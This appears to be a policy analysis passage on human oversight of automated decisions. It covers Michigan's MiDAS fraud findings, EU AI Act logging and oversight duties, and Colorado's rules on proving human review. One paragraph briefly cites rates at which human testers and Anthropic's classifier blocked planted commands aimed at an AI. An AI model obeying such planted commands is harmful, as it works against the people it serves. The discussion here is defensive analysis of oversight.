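Schlicker and colleagues suggest that human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone or no worse than the person alone. Meeting only one of these conditions can be too easy. In the last set of heart recordings, the AI was never right and the participants were right 58% of the time, so they met the first condition, but they would also have met it by tossing a coin. They would have done better without the AI, which the second condition is meant to detect.

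Requiring people to beat the better of the two is a much stricter test, but an organisation may not know in advance which one is better. The AI was ahead in the first ten recordings and behind after that. A hospital that removed its doctors because of those first ten results would have kept following the AI as its accuracy fell to zero. Over all 40 recordings, the AI alone was right half of the time. A person who slightly lowers the score of a working system may therefore be worth keeping as insurance if she can tell when it has stopped working, which most participants in this experiment could not do.

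Average accuracy can also mislead when a few mistakes are far more serious than the rest. In the earlier example, a person turns the strong AI's 90 correct answers into 86. Over 1,000 decisions, she adds 40 mistakes, which cost $2,000 if each ordinary mistake costs $50. But if one of the 1,000 recommendations would cause a loss of $100,000 and she has a 14% chance of stopping it, about the rate at which testers blocked the planted commands, she saves $14,000 on average. Her review is then worthwhile if her time costs less than $12,000. If an automated check could stop the same disaster 89% of the time, as Anthropic's classifier did with those commands, the company would save far more by using it and would need a better reason to keep asking her to approve every recommendation.

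## Michigan's benefit-fraud decisions and the record-keeping rules of today

A benefits agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud can take money from people who have just lost their jobs. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued fraud findings through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied fixed rules and did not learn from past cases. Many findings took effect without any employee looking at them first. The agency later reopened the findings in bulk and reversed a large share of them.

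The Michigan case shows what can happen when no person approves an agency's decisions and the agency doesn't routinely check their outcomes, but it is weak evidence about whether approval would have prevented the errors. It is also a useful test for newer laws in the European Union and Colorado. A law could separately require an organisation to prove that a person reviewed a decision, to check whether its decisions were right, or to reopen the wrong ones.

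### How the software accused people

MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with what employers had reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Some mismatches came from how the software handled pay. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. If the software has only the quarterly total and spreads it evenly, she appears to have earned $600 in every week of her claim.

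The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and the software could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

### Two reversal rates

This outline of the case is well established, but the reversal rates are less certain. The press commonly reports that the agency reversed roughly 85% of the findings the software made alone and 44% of those in which an employee had some part. Another reported figure, 93%, is for an earlier batch of automated findings. These figures need checking against the agency's own review before anyone relies on them, and they are included here only to show what a gap between the first two rates could mean.

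The gap does not prove that employees made the findings more accurate, because cases were not assigned to them at random. Suppose the software wrongly accused 90% of the people who ignored the questionnaire and 40% of those who answered it. If people who ignored it made up 90% of the fully automated findings and 8% of the findings that involved employees, the error rates would be 85% and 44%, even if employees never changed a result.

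The same rates could also occur when employee review prevents many wrong findings. Suppose the software flags 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and employees drop 73 of the wrong accusations before the agency issues findings. That leaves 27 findings, of which 12 are wrong, or 44%. To distinguish the two explanations, a checker would need to know how cases reached employees and how many accusations employees dropped. An agency that stores only its final findings has no record of how many were dropped.

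"Some human involvement" is also vague. It could mean that an employee weighed the evidence, or only that she typed in a missing date. A reversal doesn't always mean that the accused person was honest, since an agency may reverse a finding because it cannot prove intent or never gave proper notice. But even if we interpret the evidence as favourably to the employees as possible, a process is a poor safeguard if 44% of its accusations are later reversed.

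### Reopening thousands of cases

People who had lost money complained and appealed, and lawyers brought a federal lawsuit in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that August, almost two years after it began. It finished its main review of the old cases in 2017 and refunded about $21 million.

Bulk reopening, unlike reopening a single failed repair, starts when the agency discovers that a method was faulty, so it has to find everyone affected, including people who never complained. It must select the cases by date and software version, trace the people, re-examine the evidence, cancel debts and return the money it collected. Each step depends on records. For example, if the agency does not link a seized tax refund to the finding that caused it, it can reverse the finding and still keep the money.

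A refund also doesn't repair every loss. A person who borrowed to pay the penalty still owes the interest, and someone who went bankrupt doesn't get her credit rating back. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sought damages for such harm. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about nine years after the first fraud findings.

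### Appeal reversals as an early warning

An agency that handles appeals already has an outcome check if someone counts the results. In an invented example, an agency issues 1,000 fraud findings, 50 people appeal, and judges reverse 40. Judges overturned 80% of the findings they examined, which should prompt an immediate investigation, even though the agency could report that 96% of all its findings stood.

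The appeals alone don't give the true error rate. Judges ruled that 40 findings were wrong and 10 were right, but nobody has examined the other 950, so the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 80% error rate among appeals too high an estimate for all findings. However, people who never saw the notice can't appeal, and in Michigan those may have been the people the software was most likely to accuse wrongly.

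A small random sample of the findings that nobody appealed would deal with this problem. Suppose the agency would accept an error rate of 10%. It asks experienced staff to re-examine 20 findings and decides to stop the software if at least seven are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the software would fail this test only about once in 400 times. At 44%, it would fail more than four times in five, and at 85% it would almost certainly fail.

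The agency's staff could review the sample within weeks of the first findings because pay records from the weeks in question already exist, whereas a hospital sometimes has to wait for an illness to develop. Staff would need to ask employers for weekly pay, since rechecking the same quarterly totals would repeat the software's mistake.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

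Recruitment is another high-risk use. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview. It concludes that none of the Act's exemptions applies, in particular because the scores will materially influence the decision. The employer can't avoid the duties just by having a manager choose from the list.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits agency bought such software, four of the duties would bear most directly on its failures:

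- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically while it runs, so that people can trace risks and monitor its performance. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance.
- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and reject its output or stop it. The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
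- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The agency must watch how the system operates, following the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.
- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply.

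Post-market monitoring comes closest to an outcome check. But the provider must analyse performance, while the agency holds the results of appeals, and the Act does not list reversals on appeal as a figure that the agency must send to the provider. A provider could therefore track crashes and response times carefully without learning that judges were overturning most of the findings.

A provider that discovers its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. That would stop new errors, but the Act does not require the deployer to review its earlier decisions. People affected by a high-risk decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, which may help them appeal under national law, but only if they know about the decision.

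### Logs that expire before the answer arrives

Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. An agency that deletes everything after six months may therefore be breaking the Act if its cases take longer to resolve. But six months is the only number in the rule, so an administrator setting up automatic deletion is likely to choose it.

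Colorado's new law requires companies to keep records for at least three years after a decision. The table applies both minimum periods to Michigan's dates.

| | First findings (October 2013) | Last findings (August 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month minimum ends | April 2014 | February 2016 |
| Three-year minimum ends | October 2016 | August 2018 |
| Agency finishes its main review | 2017 | 2017 |

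If the agency had kept logs for six months, it would have lost the records of its first findings long before it stopped using the software, and the records of its last findings before it finished the review. Keeping logs for three years would have preserved the records of the later findings but not the earliest. The agency might still have had the letters and payment records in its case files, but these might not show which rule or data led to an accusation.

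A better retention period would be based on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right. If people have one month to appeal, judges take six months and the agency audits its results once a year, a log may be needed for 19 months. The agency should also suspend deletion for every case that used the same software version as soon as it suspects a fault. Keeping logs longer gives people more time to steal or misuse the personal data they contain. One compromise is to delete most of the data on schedule but keep a random sample of the logs, along with the software version and final result for every case.

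### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. To meet that test, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill replaces a broader 2024 state law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

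Companies could easily claim that a score had not influenced the manager who saw it, so Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes the rules in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). They presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may also materially influence a decision by filtering or organising the information that the decision-maker considers, or by making the decision without meaningful human involvement.

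California sets a higher threshold for coverage than Colorado. Its regulations focus on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A manager who looks at a score and then interviews every candidate is initially covered by Colorado's law but may never be covered by California's rules.

### Evidence that a person really decided

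An employer can rebut Colorado's presumption with evidence about how the person reached the decision. Staney lists what the rules accept:

- The person independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority and the expertise to carry out her own review.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

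In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the person at the top of the list.

This demand for proof of review is much stricter than requiring a log entry marked "approved". Employers would have to record what the manager read and how much time she had, which few do now. Staney says that in 20 years in the industry he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision.

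The last item is the weakest evidence. A manager who rejects the tool's advice shows that she can disagree with it, but not that she was right to. She might have made the same choice without seeing the advice, as the Dane County judges probably often did. An employer that needs overrides for its files could also encourage managers to reject a few good recommendations. None of the evidence in Staney's list concerns whether the people hired did well in the job.

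An earlier option would have produced a more useful record. One of two standards that the Attorney General considered in August would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output (National Law Review, *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, 2026). A later checker could compare that judgement with the final decision and count how often the tool changed the manager's mind, and how often the change was for the better. Judging first did not, however, protect participants in the heart-recording study from bad advice.

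If the employer's rebuttal succeeds, the tool is treated as not having materially influenced the decision. The law's duties then do not apply, so the rejected applicant has no right under it to an explanation or a second review. Evidence of a careful first review therefore replaces a later check. That is reasonable if careful reviews are usually right, but the employer does not have to show that they are.

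### A second review on request

When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision. According to Staney, the employer then has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. An applicant who asks as soon as the explanation arrives could have an answer within about 75 days of the rejection, far sooner than most people in Michigan got one.

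The Colorado General Assembly defined this review as one in which the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence available, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its main limitations and the principal factors behind the result. A reviewer who checked the payslips of the woman whose quarterly pay the software spread evenly would probably have found the mistake.

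But a company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules set out when it can decline, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports. People can demand that a company correct wrong facts, but not predictions or scores. The review starts only when somebody asks for it, so a person who overlooks the notice gets no benefit.

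The statute also treats each request separately. If a reviewer finds that a software fault caused one wrongful rejection, the statute does not require the company to look for other people affected by the same fault. The records may include the version of the tool and a log of changes to it, which could make such a search possible, but the company has to keep only what is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute does not mention the later result of a decision.

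### Proof, outcome checks and reopening compared

| Rule | Proof that a person reviewed the case | Check of outcomes | Reopening of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU logging | Only for certain biometric systems | No, though logs can supply data for one | No |
| EU human oversight | Requires capable overseers, but no record of each review | No | No |
| EU monitoring by deployers and providers | No | Partly, through data on performance and risk | No, but the provider must fix or withdraw a faulty system |
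| Colorado's presumption | Yes, if the company wants to rebut it | No | No |
| Colorado's review on request | Sets a standard for the second review | Only for the case that the person challenges | One case at a time, where commercially reasonable |
| Colorado's record-keeping | Whatever is needed to demonstrate compliance | No | No |

Colorado could add an outcome check with little extra work by requiring each company to count the second reviews it completes and how many of them change the decision. From January 2028, the Attorney General must report every year on enforcement actions and on the time companies received to correct violations. The statute does not require a count of reversed decisions, which would identify a tool like MiDAS more directly.

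### Whether these laws would have covered MiDAS

The EU's AI Act might not apply to a system like MiDAS. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A benefits agency could therefore use rule-based software to accuse thousands of people and have none of the duties above, even though the harm to those people would be the same as if it had used AI.

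Colorado's definition of technology is broader and would include fixed rules. It also lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. But according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encourages them to comply voluntarily. The statute also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. A lawyer could argue that punishing past fraud isn't prevention, but an agency like Michigan's would still be exempt because it is part of a state government.

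Enforcement is uncertain for the companies that Colorado does cover. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules still need a formal opinion from the Attorney General and become final 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption, or until about 17 December, to ask for an injunction. Under a court order from April, the state can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. Legal 500 notes that the state can't open investigations into them either. If the order stays as it is, the state may be unable to enforce the law against decisions companies make in that period, even if it wins the case.

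Businesses object that they have too little time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least a year between when the final rules are published and when the duties begin. The Attorney General had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions. He also complains that the state published no quantitative estimate of the costs.

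The state has not planned for much routine inspection either. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and individuals get no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation that the Attorney General thinks can be corrected, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff time, the Attorney General will probably depend on complaints, as Michigan did, and people who don't know that software contributed to a decision are unlikely to complain about it.
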